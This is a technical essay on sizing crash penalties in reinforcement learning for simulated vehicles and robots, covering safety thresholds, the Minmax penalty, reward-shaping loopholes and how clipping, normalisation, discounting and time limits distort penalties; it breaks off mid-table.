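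Using the same very large penalty for every failure makes an agent treat minor failures like serious ones. Nangue Tasse and colleagues observe that breaking a vase is less serious than hitting a baby, but an agent penalized equally for both will take the same long detour around each. Idling can also cause harm. An ambulance that stays in its garage avoids a crash but leaves its patient without care, and a car that stops in a traffic lane may be hit from behind.

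A very large penalty therefore suits tasks where a useful policy carries almost no risk, or where the designer would rather have no action than a small chance of failure. For ordinary driving, it makes more sense to decide what crash risk would justify cancelling a trip and calculate the penalty from that. The penalty may still be large. A designer who would cancel at a one-in-a-million risk needs a penalty of 100 million on this route, but the agent will still drive if its crash risk is lower than that.

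### A car that would not park

In *Optimal Reward Shaping*, Özkaya and Gauger (2026) trained an agent to reverse a simulated car into a space between two parked cars. With badly chosen rewards, the agent learned what they call a "cautious coward" policy, which avoided collisions by keeping the car still on the road or spinning it outside the parking area. They attribute this to a collision penalty that outweighed the reward for success.

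The search covered 14 settings, 11 for the reward and three for the learning algorithm. The collision penalty could range from 0 to 50. Policies trained during the initial sampling of settings averaged 26.7 out of 100 for parking quality, and the best combination scored 95.6. Because all 14 settings could change at once and no run isolated the penalty, we can't tell from the scores how much of the inaction it caused.

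The reward formula suggests that the penalty was not large enough to make idling optimal for a skilled driver. A successful finish gives a reward of at least 94, and a collision gives a penalty of at most 50. If every attempt ends in one or the other, trying has a positive expected return once the car succeeds about 35% of the time, and the tuned car succeeded far more often than that. This estimate ignores discounting and the penalties for manoeuvring, but it also ignores the time and distance penalties that a car waiting on the road receives at every step.

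But a beginner that crashes on 30% of its trips on the 100-step drive should park at any penalty above about 283, even if it could learn to drive well enough to make driving worthwhile at a penalty of thousands. This fits Özkaya and Gauger's account of an agent that learns early in training that entering the space is dangerous. Knox and colleagues discuss the same objection to heavy penalties and reply that designers should leave the true reward unchanged and help the beginner in other ways, such as giving it a better starting policy.

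Some of the cars entered the parking lane and then jittered in place without finishing. A different part of the reward may have made inaction optimal in these cases. A car could earn up to 1 for every step it spent in the lane, or up to 500 over a full episode, while finishing earned about 100 and ended the episode. These figures assume the success multiplier of 1 given with the formula. Özkaya and Gauger also list a search range of 50 to 300 for the multiplier, and at those values finishing would earn far more than staying in the lane.

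### Paying a robot to move

When an agent freezes, researchers often reward movement. In *Nonholonomic Narrow Dead-End Escape with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xiong and Chen (2025) trained a small car-like robot to manoeuvre out of narrow dead ends. The robot received 500 for reaching the goal, −100 for a minor collision and −500 for a crash. To discourage freezing, Xiong and Chen added |v| + |ω| to the reward at each step, where v is the robot's speed and ω its rate of turn. Another term, v cos θ, rewarded movement towards the exit.

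The bonus rewards any movement, useful or not. The robot's speed ranges from −1 to 1, and at full speed with the wheels fully turned, it turns at a rate of about 3.58. It can therefore collect a bonus of about 4.58 per step by rocking back and forth over a few centimetres. The reward term for moving towards the exit does not discourage this, because its gains and losses roughly cancel. An episode lasts up to 500 steps, and successful escapes took 68 steps on average. The table gives approximate returns for a robot that moves at full speed and hits nothing.

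| | Undiscounted | With their discount factor of 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Stand still | 0 | 0 |
| Rock back and forth, wheels straight | 500 | 99 |
| Rock back and forth, wheels fully turned | 2,290 | 455 |
| Escape in 68 steps, driving straight at the exit | 636 | 354 |
| Escape in 68 steps, wheels fully turned throughout | 812 | 482 |

Without discounting, rocking in place returns almost three times as much as the best escape in the table. With discounting, the two returns are close, and which is higher depends on how much steering the escape needs. Xiong and Chen's statement that the collision penalty far exceeds any gain from the shaping terms is true of a single step, but 109 steps of rocking earn enough reward to offset a crash penalty.

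The bonus stops the robot from standing still, but it can also make the robot less likely to risk an escape. With only the goal reward and the crash penalty, an attempt is better than standing still if it succeeds more than half the time. With the bonus, the robot can earn 2,290 by rocking in place, so if future rewards aren't discounted, no attempt is worthwhile, however safe.

The trained robot did not do this. It escaped from about 72% of dead ends it had not seen before, compared with 37% for the best of three conventional planners. Discounting probably helped, and a learning algorithm does not always find the loophole with the highest reward. Xiong and Chen did not report training the robot without the bonus, so it is unclear whether the bonus was needed to prevent freezing.

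A designer can instead penalize idleness, which makes parking less attractive without rewarding needless movement. The reward in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving* (2025) includes a penalty of 3.5 for unnecessary idling, a base penalty of 5 for a collision and another 5 for ending the episode. If the idling penalty applies at every idle step, three steps total 10.5, slightly more than the 10 for a collision that incurs only the base penalty and ends the episode. A car stuck behind an obstacle could then get a higher return by crashing, unless the code counts that wait as necessary.

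## How large must the penalty be to make safe behaviour optimal?

If an agent always has a safe option, a large enough finite crash penalty makes every optimal policy safe. The required size depends on the dense rewards, the discount factor and the number of steps between the mistake that makes a crash unavoidable and the crash itself. This delay matters most when the agent discounts heavily, because a late penalty then has little effect on its choice.

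### When a crash becomes unavoidable

A car doing 100 km/h ten metres from a pedestrian has not hit anyone yet, but the driver can no longer brake in time. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, call such a state irrecoverable, a non-failure state from which every sequence of actions ends in failure. They group irrecoverable states with failures as unsafe and call all other states safe. An unsafe action leads from a safe state to an unsafe one. In this example, the unsafe action was what the driver did at the last moment when braking would still have worked.

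The designer has to specify the failure states but not the irrecoverable ones, which would take detailed knowledge of how the car moves to list. The proof requires a limit H on the number of steps from an unsafe action to the crash. For a car, the stopping time from top speed gives a rough limit, since a collision that braking can't prevent must happen before the car would have stopped. The proof also assumes a deterministic environment, in which the same action in the same state always has the same result.

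### The bound and its proof

Suppose a crash puts the agent in an absorbing state, where it incurs a penalty of c at every step forever. Everywhere else, the reward per step lies between r_min and r_max. Thomas and colleagues ask how large c must be for the worst result of a safe action to beat the best result of an unsafe one.

At best, an unsafe action earns r_max for H steps before the payments begin. Its return is then

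[r_max(1 − γ^H) − cγ^H] / (1 − γ)

A safe action leads to a state from which the agent can avoid crashing forever. Even if it earns the lowest possible reward at every step from then on, its return is

r_min / (1 − γ)

Requiring the safe return to be the larger one and rearranging gives

c > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max

If c meets this condition, every safe action has a higher value than every unsafe action in the same state. An optimal policy that starts in a safe state therefore never crashes.

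Most reward functions charge for a crash once. Paying c at every step forever is worth c/(1 − γ) at the time of the crash, so the equivalent one-time penalty C must satisfy

C > [(r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max] / (1 − γ)

Thomas and colleagues make the same conversion in their learning algorithm, which assigns a value of −c/(1 − γ) to every failure state. At γ = 0.99, the one-time penalty is 100 times the per-step penalty c, so a designer who uses their formula to find c but subtracts it only once will make the penalty 100 times too small.

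In the proof, H starts at the unsafe action, but in the paper's formal assumption it starts at the irrecoverable state one step later. A designer who measures the delay from the irrecoverable state should therefore add 1 to it. In the formula, the penalty comes one step after the last dense reward. If the code adds the penalty to that last reward instead, a penalty γ times as large is enough.

### Three worked cases

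The bound is easier to read as the sum of two amounts:

C > −r_min/(1 − γ) + (r_max − r_min)(γ^−H − 1)/(1 − γ)

The amount −r_min/(1 − γ) is the most the agent could lose by continuing safely forever, a loss it would avoid by crashing. The rest is the most it could gain over the worst safe course between the unsafe action and the crash. Because the agent collects this gain before it receives the penalty, the formula divides by γ^H to convert the gain to its value at the time of the crash.

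| Discount factor | Steps to failure | Rewards per step | Losses a crash would end | Gain before the crash | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 10.6 | 10.6 |
| 0.99 | 10 | −1 to 0 | 100 | 10.6 | 110.6 |
| 0.99 | 40 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 49.5 | 49.5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 18.7 | 18.7 |
| 0.9 | 40 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 667 | 667 |

If the discount factor is 0.99, rewards range from 0 to 1 and the crash comes after ten steps, a penalty of about 10.6 cancels the maximum reward the agent can collect before crashing.

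Shifting the rewards down to between −1 and 0 raises the threshold to about 110.6. The agent still gains at most 10.6 by heading for the crash, but it may now lose 1 at every step it survives, for a discounted total of 100.

With a discount factor of 0.9 and forty steps to failure, the threshold for rewards from 0 to 1 rises to about 667. The longer delay alone raises it only to 49.5, and the lower discount factor alone only to 18.7. The combined effect is so large because a penalty forty steps away counts for only 1.5% of its face value when the agent chooses. A penalty of 667 is then worth about 9.9, the same as the discounted total of forty steps at the maximum reward.

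Lowering the discount factor can raise or lower the penalty needed. With rewards from −1 to 0 and ten steps to failure, lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.9 reduces the threshold from 110.6 to 28.7, because the agent also gives less weight to the losses it would avoid by crashing.

Without discounting, the gain before the crash is the range of the rewards multiplied by H. If a vehicle on the 100-step drive must decide at the start whether to take a road blocked at step 50, it commits itself 50 steps before the crash. The formula then gives a threshold of 50, the same as the comparison of returns. If the vehicle could see the obstacle and needed only 10 steps to stop, a penalty above 10 would be enough.

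### Imperfect models and random environments

An agent that plans with a learned model may be unable to predict exactly what its actions will do. Thomas and colleagues extend the guarantee to models that predict a set of possible next states, provided the set always contains the true next state. The agent values each action by the worst state in its set, so it may undervalue an action but never overvalues one. The penalty keeps the value of every unsafe action below r_min/(1 − γ), so any action whose pessimistic value reaches that level must be safe. Where the model is very uncertain, the pessimistic value of every action may fall below that level, and the guarantee then no longer applies.

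*Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) applies the same reasoning to offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded data. It adapts the bound to cap the estimated value of actions that are unsafe or poorly covered by the data, so that a high dense reward cannot make them look better than safe ones.

In an appendix, Thomas and colleagues outline a version of the bound for random environments, where an action is unsafe if even the best continuation crashes with probability p or more. They assume that such an action leads to a crash within H steps with probability at least q. Their formula for the penalty divides by qγ^H − p, but they note that q cannot exceed p, so the divisor is negative. With rewards from 0 to 1, no positive penalty then satisfies the inequality from which the formula is derived.

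The algebra fails because the definition allows a safe action and an unsafe one to be almost equally risky. If one leads to a crash 9.99% of the time and the other 10%, a larger penalty lowers both values by nearly the same amount. The argument would work if the two kinds of action differed clearly in risk. Suppose that after a safe action the agent can keep its crash risk below 1%, while an unsafe action leads to a crash within ten steps at least half the time. With γ = 0.99 and rewards from 0 to 1, the same algebra gives a sufficient one-time penalty of about 124. This is far above the 10.6 of the deterministic case, mainly because an agent that takes the unsafe action may now avoid crashing and earn the maximum reward forever.

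### Why a larger penalty can be harmless

Massiani and colleagues reach a similar threshold through viability theory, the mathematics of keeping a system within limits. The theory centres on the viability kernel, the set of all states from which the system can avoid failure forever. The system can stay in the kernel, but will fail if it leaves. They assume a single limit T on the time to failure from any state outside the kernel, much like the H of Thomas and colleagues.

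Under this assumption, a finite threshold provably exists. With any penalty above it, every optimal policy that starts in the kernel avoids failure and earns the highest return of all policies that never fail. The resulting value function is called a safe value function.

The proof compares the values of states inside and outside the kernel. Outside it, the agent incurs the penalty within T steps whatever it does, so a large enough penalty can make the value of every such state as low as the designer likes. Inside it, the agent can always follow the best policy that never fails, whose return does not depend on the penalty. Once the penalty is large enough, leaving the kernel is therefore worse than staying, from every state in it. The optimal agent then never incurs the penalty, so increasing it further changes neither the agent's return nor its best policy.

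For the first worked case, their formula gives a threshold of about 11.6 instead of 10.6, because it allows for one more dense reward at the moment of failure. But it can also give a much lower threshold, because it uses the value of the best safe policy from the worst state in the kernel, whereas Thomas and colleagues assume that a safe agent may earn r_min forever. In the case with rewards from −1 to 0, earning r_min forever means a loss of 100. If a safe action always leaves the agent able to limit its total loss to 20, a penalty just above 20/0.99¹⁰, or about 22, is enough, instead of 110.6.

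#### How delay raises the threshold

In continuous time, the threshold contains the factor e^(T/τ), where T is the time to failure and τ is the agent's discounting time scale, or roughly how far ahead it looks. The required penalty therefore grows exponentially with T once T is long compared with τ. A discount factor of 0.99 per step corresponds to a τ of about 100 steps, and 0.9 to about 9.5.

Massiani and colleagues work through the example of a robot on a shelf. It loses reward at a rate of 1 per unit of time until it reaches the far end, where the reward is zero. If it drives off the near edge, it gains reward at a rate of 1 while it falls, then breaks. With a shelf one unit long, a robot speed of 0.2 and τ = 1, their formula gives these thresholds:

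| Time to hit the ground | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 |
| 2 | 13.7 |
| 4 | 107.8 |

Making the robot more patient can raise the penalty needed to deter it from falling. For a fall lasting 1, the threshold drops from about 59 at τ = 0.2 to 4.2 at τ = 1.5, then climbs to 5.4 at τ = 10 and approaches 6 as discounting disappears. Without discounting, crossing the whole shelf reduces the robot's total reward by 5 and falling increases it by 1, so the penalty must offset a gain of 6 to deter a robot at the near edge from falling.

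The researchers conclude that when one doomed state leads to another, it is better to penalise the earlier one. In the worked case with γ = 0.9 and forty steps to failure, the penalty threshold would fall from 667 to about 7 if the designer could detect after five steps that the crash had become unavoidable and end the episode there. The detector must be reliable, though, because a false alarm would penalise the agent for a state from which it could have recovered.

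#### How dense rewards raise the threshold

The placement of the dense rewards matters as much as their size. Massiani and colleagues tested this on a simplified satellite with a thruster that moves it towards or away from a planet. The satellite must settle at a given distance, and it fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range. They used a discount factor of 0.6, so the agent gives little weight to rewards more than a few steps ahead.

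When the satellite received a reward of 1 at the target state and 0 everywhere else, any positive penalty was enough. A second version gave it a reward of 1 for being near the right distance at any speed. A satellite moving too fast to avoid failure could now collect that reward before failing, and the threshold rose to 111. Another version subtracted 1 for moving fast and a further amount for using the thruster. This lowered the return of some safe trajectories, and the penalty had to be at least 136. Positive rewards inside the viability kernel and negative rewards outside it never raise the threshold, but to use only those, a designer needs to know roughly where the kernel's boundary lies.

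### Why a large penalty can still stop a vehicle

The theorem of Massiani and colleagues covers deterministic systems that start in the viability kernel. On the three-option drive, crashes are random and only parking rules them out, so the theorem does not conflict with the finding that a penalty of 100,000 makes the vehicle stay parked.

If the designer requires that the vehicle never crash, the best policy that meets this requirement is to park, and a very large penalty produces that policy. The theorem guarantees only that a larger penalty won't spoil the best risk-free policy, which may be useless.

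Even stopping can be risky, as for a car in fast traffic, so a system may have no state from which it is certain to avoid failure. Massiani and colleagues write that their definition of safety doesn't suit such systems and expect penalties to do harm there. They suggest setting a permitted level of risk instead.

Randomness can also remove the finite threshold. Suppose the vehicle can choose any speed v between 0 and 1, earning 100v for the route and crashing with probability 0.01v². Ignoring the progress that a crash cuts short, its expected return is

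100v − 0.01v²C

For C above 5,000, the best speed is 5,000/C. At C = 10,000 the vehicle drives at half speed, and at C = 1,000,000 it drives at 0.5% of full speed. However large the penalty, a slightly slower speed would be safer than the one the vehicle chooses. This can't happen in a deterministic system, because a given course of action either ends in a crash or doesn't.

Two other assumptions can fail even without randomness. The first is that the time to failure has an upper limit, which smooth mathematical models often lack. An idealised pendulum released very close to its balance point, for example, can take arbitrarily long to fall. Massiani and colleagues argue that real systems usually fail within a bounded time and that such models are unreliable on this point. The second assumption is that the value function is exact. A neural network approximates values, and an error outside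 the kernel can spread to states inside it, so Massiani and colleagues leave open whether a finite penalty still guarantees safety in that case.

### The Minmax penalty

For random environments, Nangue Tasse and colleagues derive the threshold that came to 100,000 on the three-option drive. They call it the Minmax penalty:

(r_max − r_min) × D / K

D is the diameter, the largest expected number of steps to the end of an episode over all starting states and all policies that are certain to finish. K is the controllability, which measures how much the agent's choices affect its safety. Each pair of policies has a state where their probabilities of ending safely differ most, and K is the smallest of these differences over all pairs. The rewards are undiscounted, and their range must include the zero that the agent receives after the episode ends.

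The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an optimal policy were not the safest available. Switching to the safest policy would lower the crash probability by at least K in some state, which would reduce the agent's expected penalty there by at least K times the full penalty. The agent would lose at most (r_max − r_min) × D in dense reward. If the penalty is above the Minmax value, the reduction is larger than the loss, so the original policy could not have been optimal.

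In the paper's simplest example, the agent loses 1 reward per step and can reach either an unsafe state in one step or the goal in two. Nothing is random, so D is 2 and K is 1, and the formula gives a penalty of 2. This is exactly right, since the agent loses 2 on its way to the goal, and with any smaller penalty it would lose less by ending the episode early in the unsafe state.

However, the definition of controllability, K, has a flaw. The paper gives deterministic tasks a K of 1, but many of these tasks have two policies that both always reach the goal, perhaps by routes of different lengths. The difference in safety between those policies is 0, which makes K zero and the penalty infinite. The formula works as intended only if K ignores pairs of policies that are equally safe from every state.

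#### Is every smaller penalty unsafe?

The 2023 theorem also states that any penalty below the Minmax value makes the optimal policy unsafe, whatever the task's rewards. A task with a single choice refutes this. The agent chooses between a goal with reward 0 and an unsafe state with reward −0.5. Task rewards may lie anywhere from −1 to 0, and D and K are both 1, so the Minmax penalty is 1. The penalty actually used is only 0.5, yet the agent chooses the goal because 0 is more than −0.5.

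This example does support a weaker claim, that a penalty below 1 is safe for some tasks in this environment but not for all of them. If the reward at the goal were −1, which the range of rewards allows, the agent would prefer the unsafe state at −0.5. The Minmax penalty is therefore useful to a designer who must choose one penalty before knowing the task. In the three-option drive, parking becomes best at a penalty of 79,960, but if slow driving earned 1 per step instead of 0.8, that threshold would rise to 99,950, close to the formula's 100,000.

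The remaining gap of 50 shows that the formula is not quite exact even in this weaker sense. Nangue Tasse and colleagues revised the claim in a 2024 workshop poster. They define the Minmax penalty as the smallest penalty that makes optimal policies safe regardless of the task's rewards, and they use the diameter and controllability only to bound it from above and below. They also state that estimating it accurately is NP-hard, so an efficient method for the general case is unlikely to exist.

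#### Letting the agent set its own penalty

Because the diameter and the controllability are hard to measure, the 2023 paper replaces them with an estimate that the agent makes as it learns. The agent records the lowest and highest rewards it has received and the lowest and highest values it has estimated for any state, all starting at zero. The penalty is the gap between the highest and lowest estimated values, or the size of the lowest reward if that is larger. Whenever the agent enters an unsafe state, the algorithm replaces the reward with this penalty and carries on learning as usual.

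The algorithm uses the gap between the values in place of (r_max − r_min) × D and does not explicitly estimate K. In a random environment, accidents partly compensate for the missing estimate, because each one lowers the estimated value of risky states, which widens the gap and raises the next penalty.

Suppose, for example, that the best state is worth 1, and the agent's worst state leads to a crash half the time and to a return of 0 otherwise. With a penalty C, the worst state is worth −0.5C, so the gap between the two is 1 + 0.5C. The penalty stops growing when it equals this gap, at C = 2, which is twice what it would be without the feedback. But if a crash from the worst state is certain, as it is when the state is irrecoverable, that state is worth −C and the gap is C + 1. The gap then always exceeds the penalty, so the penalty can keep growing for as long as the agent visits such states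 and updates their values.

In *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL*, Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues (2026) simplify the idea further, using only the gap between the highest and lowest estimated values as the penalty. They present this as a practical algorithm that needs no extra settings, and they don't claim in the abstract that it gives an exact threshold.

#### Lava Gridworld and Safety Gym

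The 2023 experiments began with Lava Gridworld, a small grid in which an agent must go around a wall to reach a goal without stepping in lava. The agent receives a reward of 1 at the goal and −0.1 per step. In the standard version, a random action replaces the agent's chosen action 25% of the time. The researchers trained agents for 10,000 episodes and averaged the results over 70 runs.

They compared fixed penalties from 0 to 5. With small penalties, the agents learned to end episodes early by entering the lava. With large penalties, they were safer but took longer to settle on a policy. The learned penalty balanced safety and learning speed well. They also varied the chance of a random action from 0 to 0.5. As this chance rose, the algorithm learned larger penalties and the agents took longer, safer routes. The agents still fell into the lava more often, because they started next to it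 and could not always control their first moves.

The researchers ran a harder test in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. In a modified version of its PointGoal1 task, a robot had to drive to a series of goals among hazards. Episodes could last up to 1,000 steps, but touching a hazard ended the episode with a reward of −1. The researchers added their penalty to TRPO, a standard learning algorithm, and compared it with ordinary TRPO and two methods that limit a separately measured safety cost. They set that limit to zero and trained each method ten times.

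The robots trained by the other three methods collected high returns in short episodes that often ended in a collision. The learned penalty led to a much lower failure rate, but the paper reports this only in graphs, so the exact size of the improvement is hard to state. The main comparison also doesn't include a robot trained with a larger fixed penalty. The results are good evidence that a penalty of 1 was too small for this task, but weaker evidence that the algorithm found the right size.

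In a simpler task with one large hazard between the robot and its goal, the researchers again replaced some of the robot's actions with random ones. Over five runs at each noise level, this made little difference to the failure rate or the return. The robot had room to pass well clear of the hazard, so random actions seldom made it crash.

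## How can training go wrong when the penalty is right?

Even when a crash penalty is large enough to deter crashes and small enough to make driving worthwhile, the trained vehicle may stay still or drive into a wall. Sometimes the learning algorithm never reaches the good policy. In other cases, the code between the environment and the algorithm alters the rewards, so the agent learns from a different ratio of penalty to reward than the designer chose.

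### How a beginner gets stuck

Suppose the crash penalty on the 100-step drive is 1,000. A skilled driver that crashes halfway on 1% of trips has an expected return of 89.5, so driving well is much better than parking. A beginner that crashes on 60% of trips has an expected return of −530. Driving has a higher expected return than parking only when the crash rate is below 9.5%.

Most learning algorithms improve a policy through small changes. If the vehicle sets out with probability q, and crashes with probability p when it does, its expected return is

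q(100 − 1,050p)

While p is above 9.5%, the vehicle can raise its return immediately by setting out less often. Driving better also raises it, but only by 10.5q for each percentage point off the crash rate. A vehicle that sets out one time in a hundred gains almost nothing from better driving and has little experience to learn from. If q reaches zero before p falls below 9.5%, the policy is stuck at a local optimum, where no small change raises the return although a large one would. Parking is then a failure of training, unlike when a vehicle idles because it has no better option.

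In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) produced this kind of failure without changing the reward. They trained simulated cars with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, on a dense reward that added terms for speed, position and heading. Raising the mini-batch size (the number of samples behind each update) from 256 to 1,024 cut the average driving score from 34 to 2. On many routes the car did not drive, which earned it good rewards for position and heading but poor ones for speed. The researchers suspect that larger batches reduce the randomness that would otherwise help a policy escape a local optimum. They compare driving scores, not returns under the dense reward, so the scores alone don't prove that idling was the worse policy under that reward. But the cars had begun to accelerate by the end of training, which suggests that they were slowly leaving a poor policy.

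### Is the reward or the training at fault?

To tell whether the training or the reward is at fault, the designer can compare the returns of a competent policy and the idle policy under the same reward. The competent policy may be a scripted controller, a human driver or an agent trained on an easier version of the task. If the competent policy has the higher return, the fault lies in training. If the idle policy does, the reward is wrong for that level of skill, and better training will only make the agent idle more reliably.

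The comparison needs enough trips to include crashes. A driver that crashes on 1% of trips has a 37% chance of completing 100 test trips without one. With a penalty of 20,000, a crash-free test would give a measured return of 100, although the driver's true expected return is about −100.

The comparison is worth making twice, once with the reward as written and once with the reward the algorithm receives after any clipping, scaling and discounting. If the competent policy scores higher only under the reward as written, this processing has changed the balance.

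The same test works when the agent crashes instead of idling. Hao's robot arm collided in every episode when collisions were terminal, so the test compares reaching the goal with crashing early. If the penalty was 0.2, reaching the goal returned over 4 more than crashing early, so the reward correctly favored the goal. This fits Hao's view that the arm had failed to learn.

### What rare, large penalties do to learning

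An agent that keeps driving still learns slowly from rare, large penalties. With a penalty of 1,000, 99% of the skilled driver's trips return 100 and 1% return −950. The standard deviation is about 104, so estimating the average return with a standard error of 5 takes more than 400 trips. If the agent learns from batches of 32 trips, 73% of the batches contain no crash, and the estimated value of driving is 100. One crash in a batch lowers the estimate to 67.

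The neural network that estimates these values usually learns by reducing its squared error. Even if it predicts the average exactly, it is off by 10.5 on a safe trip and by about 1,040 on a crash. Crashes are 1% of trips but account for 99% of the squared error. Each crash also produces a gradient about 99 times as large as a safe trip does. Because all states share the network's parameters, an update from one crash can spoil estimates that were already good.

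*Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) isolated this effect in a small prediction task. A network learned to output numbers up to 1,023, but one sample in every thousand had a target of 65,535. Ordinary training worked best with a small step size, which limited the damage from the large target but meant the network learned very little from the samples in between. The paper also shows that doubling all targets quadruples the updates to a network's lower layers, because both the errors and the weights above those layers double.

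Smaller penalties also did better in a test on eight Atari games. In *Self Punishment and Reward Backfill for Deep Q-Learning*, Bonyadi, Wang and Ziaei (2020) subtracted a penalty of between 1 and 200 whenever a game reached a terminal state. Penalties of 1 and 10 gave the best average rank, and 1 gave the largest average improvement. The researchers suggest that larger penalties may produce larger gradients and delay convergence, though they did not measure the gradients. The larger fixed penalties in Nangue Tasse and colleagues' gridworld also slowed learning. Massiani and colleagues' theorem allows any penalty above the threshold, but they expect the smallest sufficient one to work best in practice, because a huge penalty can discourage exploration and cause numerical trouble.

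### Clipping and rescaling

Some programs clip rewards, replacing anything above 1 with 1 and anything below −1 with −1. DQN, a deep Q-learning program that learned many Atari games with one group of settings, did this because the games' scores differ so much in size. On the 100-step drive, clipping has this effect on a penalty of 1,000:

| | As written | Clipped |
|---|---|---|
| Complete the route | 100 | 100 |
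| Crash halfway | −950 | 48 |
| Stay parked | 0 | 0 |
| Break-even crash probability | 9.5% | none |

After clipping, even a vehicle that crashes every time gets more reward from driving than from parking. Dividing all rewards by 1,000 before clipping prevents this, since no reward then exceeds the limits.

Clipping also changed what agents learned in van Hasselt and colleagues' experiments. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, it made eating a ghost worth no more than eating a pellet, and an agent trained without clipping learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher. In *Time Pilot*, the clipped agent scored higher because the unclipped one pursued a large early reward and gave up later points.

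Dividing rewards by a running estimate of their scale preserves the ratio between them, but clipping the results can still shrink a large penalty relative to the other rewards. The VecNormalize wrapper in Stable-Baselines3, a popular software library, divides each reward by σ, the standard deviation of a running discounted return. By default, it then clips the result to between −10 and 10, so a penalty larger than 10σ is treated as 10σ.

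The effective penalty shrinks as the vehicle improves. For the beginner that crashes on 60% of trips, σ would be about 93 at γ = 0.99, mostly because of the crashes, and clipping would reduce the penalty of 1,000 to about 930. For the skilled driver, σ would be about 20.6 once the running estimate caught up. Clipping would then reduce the penalty to about 206, raising the break-even crash probability from 9.5% to 39%. A clip limit of 50 would leave the penalty intact in this example. A similar wrapper in Gymnasium lets the designer freeze the running statistics, which stops the scale from drifting.

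Many programs also normalise advantages. An advantage is an action's estimated return minus the average return the policy expects from that state. The programs subtract the mean advantage in each mini-batch and divide by the standard deviation, as *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) describes. In a simplified batch of 32 trips with one advantage per trip, where 31 are equal and one is much lower because of a crash, the crash has a normalised advantage of −√31, or about −5.6, however large the penalty is. Raising the penalty from 1,000 to 1,000,000 therefore leaves the signal to avoid crashing unchanged and weakens the others in the batch. A gap of 20 points between two safe trips, for example, would shrink from about 0.11 to 0.0001 after normalisation.

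A designer can also rescale the value network's targets and leave the reward unchanged. In Pop-Art, a method by van Hasselt and colleagues, the network predicts returns in normalised units and the program converts them back. When the scale changes, the program adjusts the last layer so that the converted predictions stay the same. Across 57 Atari games, typical gradient sizes varied by more than six orders of magnitude with raw rewards and by less than two with Pop-Art. Pop-Art did at least as well as reward clipping on 32 of the games.

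*Muesli* (2021) divides advantages by a moving estimate of their standard deviation and learns values on a non-linear scale. With its policy update, performance on two Atari games hardly changed when the researchers multiplied the advantages by factors from 0.001 to 1,000. These methods keep large rewards from destabilising the network, but crashes are still rare, so the agent still needs many trips to estimate the risk of crashing.

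### Discounting and the time step

Designers often choose a penalty by adding up undiscounted rewards and then train with a discount factor. With a reward of 1 per step and no discounting, a penalty of 60 makes parking better than crashing at step 50. At γ = 0.99, the fifty rewards add up to 39.5 and the penalty shrinks to 36.7, so crashing returns 2.8, while parking returns 0. To make parking better again, the penalty would have to exceed about 65, or about 1,737 at γ = 0.9.

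Changing the time step can distort the ratio even more. Suppose each step of the drive lasts one second, the reward is 1 per step, and the penalty is 200. To get smoother steering, the designer lets the vehicle choose an action ten times a second but keeps the reward at 1 per step.

| | 1 step per second | 10 steps per second |
|---|---|---|
| Complete the route | 100 | 1,000 |
| Crash halfway | −150 | 300 |
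| Stay parked | 0 | 0 |

A reward of 0.1 per step would restore the original returns. A reward for current speed also needs correcting, but a reward for the distance covered since the last step does not, because each step covers a tenth of the distance. MetaDrive's reward function adds these two rewards, so the balance between them depends on the length of the time step.

The discount factor needs adjusting too. If it stays at 0.99 per step, a crash 50 seconds away is now 500 steps away, and its weight falls from 0.6 to 0.007. The equivalent factor for the shorter step is about 0.999. Discount factors are easier to compare when converted to seconds. *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* (2019) used 0.9988 for its walking controller and 0.993 for the one that gets up after a fall, but the weight of a future reward halved after similar times, 5.77 and 4.93 seconds.

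These corrections don't remove every effect of the time step. *An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning* (De Asis and Sutton, 2024) identifies a mismatch between the usual discrete-time return and its continuous-time counterpart, and proposes a simple modification that brings them closer. *Making Deep Q-learning methods robust to time discretization* (2019) reports that standard deep Q-learning performs poorly with small time steps. Shorter actions change the return less, so estimation errors can more easily hide the difference between a good action and a bad one.

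Readers often can't check any of this in published work. Of the ten driving papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely, only one thoroughly described its reward function, discount factor, termination conditions and time step.

### Time limits that count as failures

Training programs usually stop an episode after a set number of steps, even if nothing has gone wrong. *Gymnasium* (2024) distinguishes termination, which depends on the state the agent reaches, from truncation, which depends on time. A program that handles both the same way can distort the penalty in two ways.

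The training code may apply the crash penalty, C, whenever an episode ends, even without a crash. On the 100-step drive, a parked vehicle then receives the penalty when its episode ends at step 100. Completing the route returns 100 − C, crashing halfway returns 50 − C, and parking returns −C, so crashing halfway returns 50 more than parking, however large C is.

Bonyadi and colleagues deliberately subtract their penalty at every terminal state, good or bad, and offer a proof that this preserves the ranking of policies. In the proof, they subtract the same amount from every return. This is correct without discounting, but in that case the penalty can't make crashing any less attractive relative to other endings. With discounting, the penalty lowers the return less when the episode ends later. At γ = 0.99, a penalty of 1 lowers a return of 10 to about 9.1 if the episode ends after 10 steps,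 but lowers a return of 9.9 only to about 9.5 if it ends after 100, which reverses their ranking.

The program may also set the value of everything after the time limit to zero. A vehicle that earns 1 per step indefinitely has a future worth 100 at γ = 0.99. If training stops every 200 steps and the vehicle can't observe the time, the effect is like a 1 in 200 chance at each step that all reward ends. Q-learning would then value the vehicle's future at about 67, so it would underestimate the reward lost in a crash by about a third.

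In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) correct this by adding the estimated value of the last state when time runs out. Trained this way in episodes of only 200 steps, the simulated robot Hopper learned to hop for at least a million steps. When the limit is part of the task itself, they instead let the agent observe the time remaining. Hopper then learned to throw itself forward at the end, because it loses no future reward by falling on the last step. Current software such as *rl-triton* (2026) builds in the distinction.

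The table summarises which changes preserve the best policy. Preserving it does not guarantee that training will find it.

| Change | Is the best policy preserved? |
|---|---|
| Multiply all rewards by one positive number | Yes |
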